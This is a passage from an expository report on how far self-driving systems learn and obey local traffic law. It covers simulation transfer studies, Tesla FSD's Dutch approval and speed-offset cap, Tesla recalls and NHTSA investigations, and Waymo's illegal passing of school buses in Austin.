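Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the driving side by flipping the Singapore map so that its traffic kept right. This raised the Boston policy's success rate there only from 42.3% to 44.0%, still well below the 55.8% it achieved in Boston. Flipping the Boston map raised the Singapore policy's success rate there from 36.7% to 38.2%. The researchers conclude that differences in lane width, junction layout and traffic density matter more than the driving side. Their Boston policy also left the road on Singapore's narrower lanes.

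However, this test is a poor measure of how often the cars drove on the wrong side, because a car that collides or spends several seconds in the oncoming lane still counts as successful if it reaches its destination. The results on the flipped maps show only that few failures depended on the driving side.

### Policies that changed sides without local practice

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained the policies in *TerraZero* without human driving data. The team, from the software company Applied Intuition and the University of California, Berkeley, built a fast simulator that takes roads from real maps and fills them with randomly placed traffic. Cars learn by self-play among parked vehicles, roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. Reward weights vary from car to car, as in Gigaflow. The cars also differ in how sharply they can accelerate and steer.

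The reward covers much more than NOMAD's. Besides collisions and leaving the road, it penalises a car for pointing away from its lane's direction of travel, reversing, running a red light and failing to stop at a stop line.

For the transfer study, the researchers trained five policies on different sets of maps: Waymo's, all four nuPlan cities, nuPlan's US cities, Las Vegas alone, and five invented towns from CARLA. Only the set with all four nuPlan cities included a place where traffic keeps left, Singapore. They then tested every policy on the Waymo maps and in each nuPlan city, using about 100 scenes per combination.

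In Singapore, the policy trained on US cities scored 0.747 for realism, compared with 0.748 for the policy trained there and 0.753 for the Waymo policy. With so few scenes, these differences are too small to be meaningful. But traffic in Singapore keeps left, so a policy that always kept right should have scored clearly lower.

The safety score is better evidence than the realism score that the policies drove on the correct side of the road in Singapore. In Wang's study, the copied Boston policy scored only 0.02 lower on realism there than the local policy, although it reached its destination far less often. The safety score is the lowest of four results, for collisions, staying on the road, driving direction and time to a possible collision, so driving against the traffic would lower it however well the car did on the other three. The five policies averaged 0.833 in Singapore, one of their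 best results anywhere, which would be very unlikely if four of them had driven on the wrong side.

### What the policies learned to follow

In the recordings from Singapore, "keep to the left of the road" and "follow the lane in its direction of travel" nearly always lead to the same path, so a policy that copies the drivers could learn either rule. The rules conflict only when the policy moves to Boston, where people drive on the right. There, the behaviour of Wang's cars fits the "keep to the left" rule.

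In TerraZero, the simulator calculates a penalty from the lane's direction, which the policy also receives as input. This makes the rule of following the lane easier to learn, but the reward does not guarantee it, because a policy that always kept right would also avoid the penalty on an ordinary two-way American street. One-way streets and manoeuvres around obstacles probably helped to distinguish the two rules, since a car there may lawfully be on the left.

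Wu and colleagues credit the random variation in vehicle handling, combined with the reward weights given to the policy as input. They did not retrain the policy without these features, so the explanation is plausible but untested. The amount of map data seems less important, because the policy trained on five CARLA towns scored almost as well as the others on average.

Self-play alone cannot be the explanation either, because Wang and colleagues also tried it in Boston only, and it did not prepare their policy well for Singapore. Their reward had no term for lane direction, and their training penalised departures from a policy that had copied Boston drivers. Either difference could explain the poor transfer. Adding a lane-direction penalty to the Boston training would help show which one matters.

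In both studies, a mapmaker has already recorded which way traffic runs in each lane, so neither policy has to use signs, markings or a handbook to find out which side of the road the local law requires. NOMAD's reward has no term for lane direction, but the lanes determine each car's starting position, heading and destination. A car that relies on cameras would first have to work out the direction of each lane, which neither study tests.

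### Rules that neither study tests

Driving on the other side of the road is only one of the differences in the previous section, and it is unusual because breaking the rule quickly causes a crash. Neither study measures whether a car obeys foreign traffic lights, gives way correctly, stops at stop signs or keeps to the speed limit.

According to Wu and colleagues, the simulator that Wang's team used has no traffic lights. TerraZero has them, but the transfer scores exclude red-light and stop-line violations. TerraZero's reward counts any crossing of the stop line on red as a violation, and the paper mentions no exception for turns. A policy trained this way would suit Britain or Japan better than Boston, where right turns on red are usually legal.

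TerraZero has a speed-limit penalty for cyclists but none for cars. Wang's maps contained no posted limits, so the researchers substituted the highest starting speed of any recorded vehicle in each area. If local drivers were speeding, the substitute would be too high, and the policy would pick up their lawbreaking from the data even though it never copied their paths.

Wang and colleagues say that local customs are hard to capture from a map and that any use on real roads would require further checks, including for compliance with local regulations.

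### Local recordings at Waymo and Wayve

Companies usually use more than a map. Wang and colleagues describe the standard method as recording human drivers in the new city and fine-tuning the policy on those recordings. Their example is Waymo, which in April 2025 was preparing to collect data in Tokyo with people driving its cars. This can teach a policy to keep left and to expect Tokyo's junctions, but also to copy Tokyo drivers' traffic violations.

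In 2025, the British company Wayve published an account of testing its system in 500 cities. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, Wayve's model could drive without local data in cities similar to those in its training, but needed local demonstrations where traffic patterns were clearly different. Wayve was describing its own system, and being able to drive in a city is a lower standard than obeying its traffic laws.

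### Tesla in the Netherlands

Tesla has made the best-documented move across a border. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the company's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), on 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026). CBS News' *Tesla owners approved to use self-driving features in Netherlands* reports that the Netherlands was the first European country to approve the system.

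European and American Teslas run different software. RDW warns that the two versions are not comparable, but its explanation does not list the differences. *Tesla's FSD Supervised approved in Netherlands*, an article on the Australian trade site techAU, reports that Tesla spent most of a year hiring test drivers in several European countries to check the software in local conditions. It does not say whether Tesla also used their driving as training data.

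One known difference between Tesla's American and European systems is how drivers set the speed. American drivers can choose among modes such as "Chill", "Hurry" and "Mad Max", and the car can exceed the speed limit. In Europe, according to Claims Journal (2026), Tesla instead offers a maximum speed that adjusts to surrounding traffic, plus an offset that lets the car exceed the limit.

Tesla supplied much of the evidence for the approval. The Next Web (2026) lists 1.6 million kilometres of data from EU roads, 4,500 tests on closed tracks and 13,000 ride-along evaluations, against more than 400 requirements. RDW also did its own testing. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, including busy city traffic and extreme weather.

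By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system, or about 600 kilometres per car. RDW reports no "relevant incidents" in that time but does not define the term. The lack of reported incidents also reflects the combined performance of the system and the driver. If the system headed for a closed lane and the driver steered away, there would be no incident to report.

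Independent researchers called the safety statistics that Tesla gave RDW misleading marketing, according to a Reuters report cited in NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). Two days later, RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). RDW says it compared European test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that did not, and that its own experts reviewed the statistics.

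The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, has asked RDW to publish the evidence. In a letter to ministers, ETSC cites US investigations of the American version and footage from Dutch roads that it says shows the system creating new risks. Neither side provides a rate at which the system breaks Dutch traffic law. Footage can prove that a violation happened but not how often violations happen, and RDW's figures, which cover far more driving, do not count violations.

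### A negotiated amount of speeding

The speed offset is the clearest case of European authorities changing how the system treats a traffic rule. Drivers could originally set it to up to 50% above the limit. RDW approved a cut to 10% on 3 November 2026 (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*).

| Speed limit (km/h) | Highest speed before | Highest speed now |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 33 |
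| 100 | 150 | 110 |
| 130 | 195 | 143 |

The offset now returns to zero each time the car starts, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*. A later update requires drivers to separately confirm any maximum speed above the displayed limit and makes the speed sign on the screen pulse red while the car is speeding. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* adds that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

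RDW justifies the offset on the grounds that exceeding the limit may sometimes be necessary for safety and the flow of traffic. Bogdoll and colleagues made a similar argument about human drivers. ETSC disagrees, and its *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the European Commission and member states to reject two of the system's speed functions.

The 10% figure came from a political negotiation. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that two member states raised the issue at a meeting in May, and that Germany's transport minister announced the 10% cap in October after reaching a deal with Tesla. Tesla can deliver the cap as a software update. A fixed cap needs no new driving data and applies however fast the drivers in the training recordings went. It is an instruction in the sense used here, although it allows the car to exceed the speed limit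 by up to 10%.

### How approval bodies check compliance

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. In the European Union, an authority such as RDW must first issue a type approval, which certifies that a vehicle or component meets the rules. For driver-assistance systems, these rules include *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024).

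A system built around one large learned policy fits such regulations poorly. Engineers cannot always guarantee that it will stay within a fixed numerical limit, and it may respond differently when they repeat a test. RDW therefore approved Tesla's system under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, an exemption for technologies that do not fit the common rules. The approval is provisional, and Tesla must report to RDW monthly instead of yearly.

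Other EU countries can recognise the Dutch approval. Nine had done so by 3 November (Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia), and Finland followed. Finland's agency had said in June that it was assessing the system's safety, particularly in Finnish conditions. France began its own road tests in September.

Elsewhere, officials have relied on the driver. An Estonian official told reporters that speeding remained a concern but that Estonia had approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. Denmark's road authority said that drivers are fully responsible for obeying speed limits, according to Claims Journal. On this view, a country can approve the system without establishing that the software has learned its traffic laws, because a licensed driver is supposed to know them. Tesla also requires drivers to complete a tutorial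 and a quiz before they first use the system.

Relying on drivers to correct the software works least well for rules that differ between countries. A Dutch driver who takes the car to Slovenia may not know the local rules, and would then have no reason to correct the software when it breaks them.

EU-wide approval of Tesla's assisted driving technology requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. They may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France will vote in favour, but Jakobi writes in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission requires further safety changes first.

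The vote would affect other manufacturers too. Under Article 40, an EU-wide authorisation would oblige the Commission to align the UN regulation with what it had authorised, according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*. Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* reports that Britain and Japan, which also take part in the UN work, have called for a pause in drafting the driver-assistance rules.

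Vehicles that drive without supervision face a stricter requirement, because no driver is there to take responsibility. A European Commission text on automated vehicles states that such a vehicle "shall drive in accordance with the traffic rules". The manufacturer must also declare the roads, areas, weather and speeds for which it designed the system. A company could therefore limit its application for approval to places whose rules it has already built in and tested, then add jurisdictions one at a time.

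## How driver-assistance systems obey traffic law on the road

The best-documented driver-assistance system is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla has recalled it twice over traffic violations, and the US regulator, NHTSA, has opened an investigation into other violations. The regulator's files describe what the cars did but seldom establish why they broke the law. An engineer may have programmed the violation, the policy may have learned it from driving data, or the software may have misread a light, sign or lane marking. Engineers can delete a programmed violation, but they usually have to change the training to correct a learned one.

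### A programmed rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla gave a limited group of drivers software that could roll through stop signs. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The software had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection. Visibility had to be good, and every road entering the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

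In the notation used earlier for formal rules, Tesla's description amounts to:

G(allway → (¬enter W (stopped ∨ (enabled ∧ slow ∧ ¬cars ∧ ¬people ∧ visible ∧ quiet))))

Here "quiet" means that all the roads have low speed limits. Without the inner bracket, this is the ordinary rule that a car may not enter until it has stopped. Tesla's engineers added the bracketed exception, which is not in California's stop-sign law, for example. Similarly, most of McKelvie's drivers stopped only when another vehicle was nearby.

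Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable the function in all 53,822 affected cars. It knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues" and that the car slowed to about 2 mph when the way was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022), although the function allowed almost three times that speed.

This is the clearest case of a programmed violation, because Tesla said it designed the function to work this way. It was also easy to correct, as Tesla switched the function off in one software release and said later releases would keep it off.

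### Four more violations in 2023

A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, every vehicle with the test version of the system, then called FSD Beta. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) describes four situations in which the car could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs":

- crossing an intersection on a "stale" yellow light, one that has been yellow for some time
- the "perceived duration" of its halt at some stop signs, particularly when nobody else was there
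- adjusting its speed in some zones where the limit varies
- leaving a turn-only lane to continue straight ahead.

NHTSA was blunter, warning that the system could "act unsafe around intersections", for example by not coming to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023). The difference in wording matters legally because California's law requires a full stop but sets no minimum time for it, so a car that halts very briefly has complied.

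Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis but recalled the cars "out of an abundance of caution". It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries. It entered only "NR", for "not reported", in the space for the cause of the defect. It said the remedy, a software update, would "improve" the four manoeuvres, but did not explain what had been wrong with them.

The entry on speed is the most informative about causes. Tesla mentions both the speed-limit signs the car detects and the offset the driver sets, and either can lead to speeding. Suppose the limit drops from 45 mph to 25. A car that misses the sign continues at 45, while a car that reads it correctly but has a driver-set offset of 20% slows to 30. Both are speeding, but better sign recognition would correct only the first. A roadside speed measurement would not identify the cause without the car's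 record of the limit it had detected.

### From written code to labelled examples

Engineers had written much of the recalled software's driving behaviour by hand. In its release notes for version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla said that a single neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. Tesla can still constrain the car with code, as it did with the European cap on speeding. But engineers have no line of code to inspect or delete for behaviour that the network produces, so the choice and labelling of training examples matter more.

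Some of the people who label those examples say that Tesla told them to ignore "no turn on red" and "no U-turn" signs. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs* summarises a report by Business Insider, which interviewed 17 current and former workers. Seven described a relaxed attitude to traffic rules, according to Quartz. One former worker called this "a driver-first mentality", meaning that the car should drive as a person would.

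Futurism quotes a separate Business Insider essay in which an anonymous employee at Tesla's Buffalo site made the same claim. The employee could be one of the 17, so the essay may not be independent confirmation. The workers described instructions to staff and did not measure how often customers' cars turned illegally.

If the accounts are accurate, such violations would result from the developer's training choices rather than from accident or ordinary programming. A developer can teach a policy to ignore a sign by leaving the sign unlabelled or by accepting examples in which drivers disobey it. In Smirnova's experiment, the fine-tuned planner obeyed far fewer signs without such labels. Tesla's network works from camera images, so it might still learn something from an unlabelled sign, but only if the drivers in its training examples obeyed the sign.

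The labellers therefore have to know the law themselves. According to Quartz's extract from the report, one batch of work could include clips from several countries, and labellers had to keep track of each country's rules. A labeller who applied American rules to a British clip could approve an illegal turn on red, and the system would receive the mistake as a correct example.

### Speeding in the training clips

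Tesla's priorities also appear to have contributed to speeding. Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla labellers and a former self-driving engineer for an investigation published in May 2026. The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla’s self-driving AI won’t ride in it* (2026) reports that at least five of the labellers said they routinely saw clips of cars speeding under FSD. Engineers and managers treated the problem as a low priority and gave more attention to rare situations such as unusual road layouts.

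In a copy of the Reuters text on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, one labeller said that cars regularly exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced its "Mad Max" mode. Another saw a car doing 60 mph in a 25-mph zone. The first account suggests that much of the speeding came from a mode that Tesla designed for more aggressive driving. The mode could also explain the second case, but the car was so far over the limit that it may have missed a sign.

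Reuters found that Tesla gave labellers special projects after bad publicity. One project, on railway crossings, followed news reports of cars that failed to stop at them. Routine speeding can occur on any road but is less likely to make the news.

The labellers' job was to study footage and train the software to avoid past mistakes, so they saw far more failures than a typical passenger would. Their accounts are good evidence that speeding recurred, but they don't show how often per mile. Seven of the nine said they would not trust the system to drive them, which reflects the same selection of clips.

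### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

NHTSA opened its main investigation of traffic violations under FSD, numbered PE25012, on 7 October 2025. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths. The table shows the kinds of violation alleged in the reports. "Crash reports" are those that manufacturers must file under a federal order.

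| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| All incidents | 44 | 11 | 3 |

The three categories total 58 only by coincidence, since some reports belong to more than one category and at least two complaints belong to none.

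About a quarter of the incidents involved a crash or fire. A violation under FSD is probably much less dangerous than that share suggests, because the federal order covers only crashes, and drivers have less reason to complain when their car runs a light harmlessly than when it hits something.

The media reports are the closest thing in the file to independent tests. NHTSA lists a year-long MotorTrend review, a Business Insider comparison of Tesla with Waymo, and a Forbes test drive. Journalists with no claim against Tesla can show that a violation happened, but their test drives cover too few journeys to show how common it is.

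Several cars failed at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, NHTSA concluded from these failures that the problem there might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action to correct it. The repeated failures suggest a cause specific to the intersection, such as the position of the lights or an error in the map, although NHTSA does not identify one.

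### Reconciling 58, 62 and 80

Later accounts give two other totals, 62 and 80. Both come from NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter the agency sent to Tesla on 3 December.

| Type of report | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 44 | 62 |
| Crash reports | 11 | 14 |
| Media reports | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 58 | 80 |

Ott's Associated Press story *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reported 62 complaints, "up from 58 reported incidents", which compares December's complaints alone with October's total from all sources. Between those months, complaints rose from 44 to 62 and the total rose from 58 to 80. Publicity may explain some of the increase, since owners who read about an investigation may report earlier incidents.

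Tesla searched its records for words people might use to describe a traffic violation. In January 2026 it still had 8,313 matches to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla said many of the matches had nothing to do with traffic violations.

NHTSA extended several deadlines, giving Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes and until 17 April to provide the last details of individual crashes. It also agreed that the answers about tests and software changes need to cover only the current FSD (Supervised). The file may therefore contain less about FSD Beta, whose earlier versions relied more on hand-written code, which would make the two approaches harder to compare.

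NHTSA opened the investigation as a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which it decides whether there may be a defect. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares*, published on 19 October 2026, still lists the review of red-light and wrong-lane incidents among Tesla's regulatory problems and mentions no finding. The violations therefore remain allegations, though police or crash reports support some of them.

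In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into how FSD responds to poor visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that this step is a sign that a safety problem may be real and significant. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, counted separately from the totals above. In several of the crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, a perception failure that would be dangerous even if the car was obeying traffic law.

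### What caused each violation

The table sets out how far the evidence identifies the origin of each kind of violation.

| Violation | Probable origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling through an all-way stop (2022 recall) | Programmed | Tesla listed the conditions |
| Crossing on a stale yellow, or halting too briefly (2023 recall) | Unknown | Tesla reported no cause |
| Speeding where the limit varies (2023 recall) | Misread signs, the driver's setting, or both | Tesla mentioned both |
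| Routine speeding | Partly a designed mode | Labellers' accounts |
| Turning despite a "no turn on red" sign | Possibly taught through labels | Workers' accounts, with no count of violations |
| Running a red light | Unknown, with some signs of misperception | Complaints about the car's display |
| Driving into an opposing lane | Unknown | Complaints and crash reports |
| Using the wrong lane at an intersection | Unknown | 2023 recall and current investigation |

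When a car runs a red light, the cause is hard to establish. Some drivers complained that the car failed to detect the light correctly and display it on the screen. If the screen showed green, the software probably misread the light, but if it showed red, the software more likely chose the wrong action. The display is only a rough guide, though, because the part of the software that draws it may not be the part that plans the car's path.

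At least some of the cars that ran red lights had first come to a complete stop. They may have responded to a green light for another lane. Or the driving policy may have learned to move off when neighbouring cars do, a misleading cue like the dashboard brake light described earlier. This normally works but fails when only the next lane has a green light. NHTSA's public description is consistent with either explanation.

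Tesla's records could settle some of these cases. For each crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It should show how the system classified the signals, signs and markings, whether those classifications were correct, whether they conflicted with the map, and what path the system planned. A system that classified a red light as green made a perception error. If it classified the light correctly and still planned to cross, the timeline would not show whether its policy had copied lawbreaking drivers or failed to learn the rule.

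Improper lane use was part of the 2023 recall and appears again in the 2025 investigation. This suggests that Tesla's update did not eliminate the problem or that later software brought it back, although some of the newer reports may concern old versions. Tesla only had to disable a function to remove the rolling stop, but to keep a car from going straight in a turn-only lane, the software must recognise the arrows, connect them to its own lane and choose a lawful route.

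### What complaints can show

A complaint can establish that a kind of violation deserves investigation. Several from the same place can show that it is repeatable, as at Joppa. Complaints cannot by themselves show how often a system breaks the law, because the number received depends on two other quantities:

reports = miles driven × violations per mile × share of violations reported

The 80 reports fit very different violation rates, depending on what share of violations people reported. Suppose, for illustration, that the reports came from a billion miles of driving with FSD. If people reported one violation in 100, there were 8,000 violations, or 8 per million miles. If they reported one in 10,000, there were 800,000, or 800 per million miles.

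NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly miles driven with FSD engaged, but the share of violations that drivers report would remain unknown. That share surely differs between violations. A driver is likely to remember swerving into oncoming traffic but may not notice a stop that was slightly too short. Speeding is absent from the three main categories in PE25012, although labellers saw it routinely. Drivers who chose a fast mode had little reason to complain about speeding.

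Complaints can also overstate the system's part in a violation, because an owner may misremember whether FSD was on or blame it for their own mistake. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

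Mandatory crash reports avoid some of these problems because the manufacturer must file them whether or not anyone complains. The federal order generally covers the more serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. However, it omits minor crashes and violations that cause no crash, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit because Tesla had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes.

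Redactions are another obstacle. In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and killed the 82-year-old driver of another car. Local news coverage did not mention driver assistance. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla had marked the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". Tesla had redacted three fields of the report, and Lambert's headline does not specify whether the car was using FSD or the simpler Autopilot.

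That uncertainty prevents any conclusion about the cause. FSD is designed to stop at stop signs, so if it was on, it failed to do so. Basic Autopilot mainly keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed, and may have had no function for stopping there. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three other deadly crashes with the same uncertainty.

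Researchers also cannot use these counts to rank Tesla against other makers. The investigation covers only Tesla, which can use data transmitted by its cars to confirm that a system was on. A manufacturer that collects less data might learn of fewer crashes even if its system broke traffic law just as often. To compare systems with each other or with human drivers, researchers would have to observe them on similar roads and count the same violations, much as Bicycle Colorado did at the intersections it studied.

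Senator Markey's office (2026) raised a related objection in a June letter to NHTSA. Drawing on Reuters reporting, the office called Tesla's claims that FSD is far safer than human driving weak and misleading, and criticized gaps in federal data. Better crash statistics would help show how safe FSD is, but they would still omit violations that cause no crash, such as running a red light at an empty junction.

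### How supervision hides violations

Public counts of violations, like the Dutch incident figures, leave out those that drivers prevent. In a hypothetical example, a system would run 100 red lights if drivers did not intervene. Attentive drivers stop it 95 times, leaving five violations. If they become less attentive and stop it only 80 times, the count quadruples to 20 with the same software.

Conversely, less driver intervention can hide an improvement in how well the software obeys the law. If an update halves the number of attempted violations to 50, but drivers trust the system more and stop only 80% of them, ten violations remain, twice the original number.

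Digital Trends calls this loss of vigilance automation complacency. Drivers pay less attention when a car handles routine journeys smoothly, even though it may still meet situations it cannot manage. Drivers can therefore be less prepared to intervene when a system that obeys nearly every traffic light runs a red one.

A count of drivers' corrections would be better evidence of what the software has learned, especially if it separated corrections for illegal driving from those for comfort or convenience. NHTSA included attempted violations in its definition of the alleged defect, and it asked when the driver steered or braked in each crash. But its detailed request for mileage does not ask for the total number of times drivers took over. Even that total would miss illegal driving that the driver did not recognise as illegal or did not mind.

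### Tesla's reply that the driver is responsible

Ott reports that Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself. In the 2023 recall, Tesla wrote that the driver must constantly supervise the system and intervene when necessary. Tesla has often cited such disclaimers when sued over serious accidents, according to the Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2026).

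In its account of PE25012, NHTSA states that the driver is fully responsible at all times, including for obeying traffic law. The agency is investigating whether FSD can act so unexpectedly that the driver has no fair chance to supervise it. Some complainants said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do, and some cars appeared to change into an oncoming lane with little notice. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash.

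Tesla's reply is strongest when the violation develops slowly, as when a car is doing 40 mph in a 30-mph zone and the driver has time to notice and slow it down. It is weaker when a car waiting at a red light sets off, because the driver has only a moment to react. The reply is also hard to reconcile with some of Musk's statements. About six months before the Reuters investigation appeared, he said that Tesla would soon allow drivers to "text and drive, essentially". Tesla had not done so when the investigation appeared, and it still required active supervision on its website.

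Responsibility is also separate from what the software has learned. If a driver stops a car from running a red light, the car obeys the law because the driver knew the rule. A robotaxi normally has nobody at the wheel to step in, so reports of robotaxis breaking traffic law matter more. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) covers a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones, and Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* covers an investigation of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses.

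## Robotaxis and the school-bus rule

When a school bus stops to pick up or drop off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a small stop sign, called a stop arm, from its side. US drivers must stop for it. Waymo's driverless cars illegally passed such buses at least 24 times in Austin, Texas, between August 2025 and mid-January 2026, including some times after the company changed its software. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations, so people outside the company can track how well its cars obeyed the rule over those months.

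In Texas, a driver who meets a stopped school bus must stop completely and wait until the bus moves again, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median. The rules for wider or divided roads vary by state, as Blad (2026) explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, so a self-driving car must recognise the bus and apply the rule for that state and type of road.

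The school-bus rule also differs from the stop-sign rule, which lets a driver go after stopping if the way is clear. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, said Waymo's cars treated a bus like a stop sign and sometimes did not stop at all.

### Two features in conflict

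Waymo explained one fault to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With this method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the road.

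The software in effect ranked keeping out of a priority vehicle's way above staying stopped for a bus with active signals, which is the reverse of the legal order. The features had been present before August without causing this behaviour. A change to Waymo's prediction software was enough to cause the violations, without a change to either rule. The remedy stopped the software from ranking the first rule above the second.

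This fault cannot explain every case. Atlanta's schools reported violations from May 2025, three months before the software release. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, but Austin alone had documented 19 violations by then.

### From the first reports to the recall

Atlanta Public Schools reported six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). On 22 September, a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped beside a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off, and passed the stop arm on the other side. This case prompted NHTSA to open a federal investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably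 happened before, since Waymo's cars covered about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault that October while analysing a rise in such events. The company installed corrected software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It wrote to the Austin district on 5 November to say that updates were in place.

The district's lawyers replied on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one of those five, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo declined to suspend service, according to Axios'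 *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Those five violations are weaker evidence against the update than the district suggested. The last of the 19 took place on 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo finished installing the update three days later, so the cars involved may still have had the old version.

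A violation on 1 December is stronger evidence because every car had the update by then. A district official said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* that the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo passed it. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but included no further repair because Waymo counted the November update as the remedy.

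### Violations after the update

In early December, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and collected data for four hours. The company later said the data covered "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that it also wanted its cars to recognise a bus's signals better. This would address a different fault from the one in the recall. A person who knows the rule can usually apply it to an unfamiliar model of bus without practice.

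Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. On 19 December, a car slowed but did not stop completely as an adult and a child crossed in front of it. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that children were visible in seven of the first 22 recordings.

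The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot impose penalties, lists another violation on 14 January. Including that one, Austin recorded six violations in just over eight weeks after the update, or about 0.7 a week, roughly half the earlier rate. Schools were closed for part of that time, so the real improvement was probably smaller. Six cases are also too few to measure it well.

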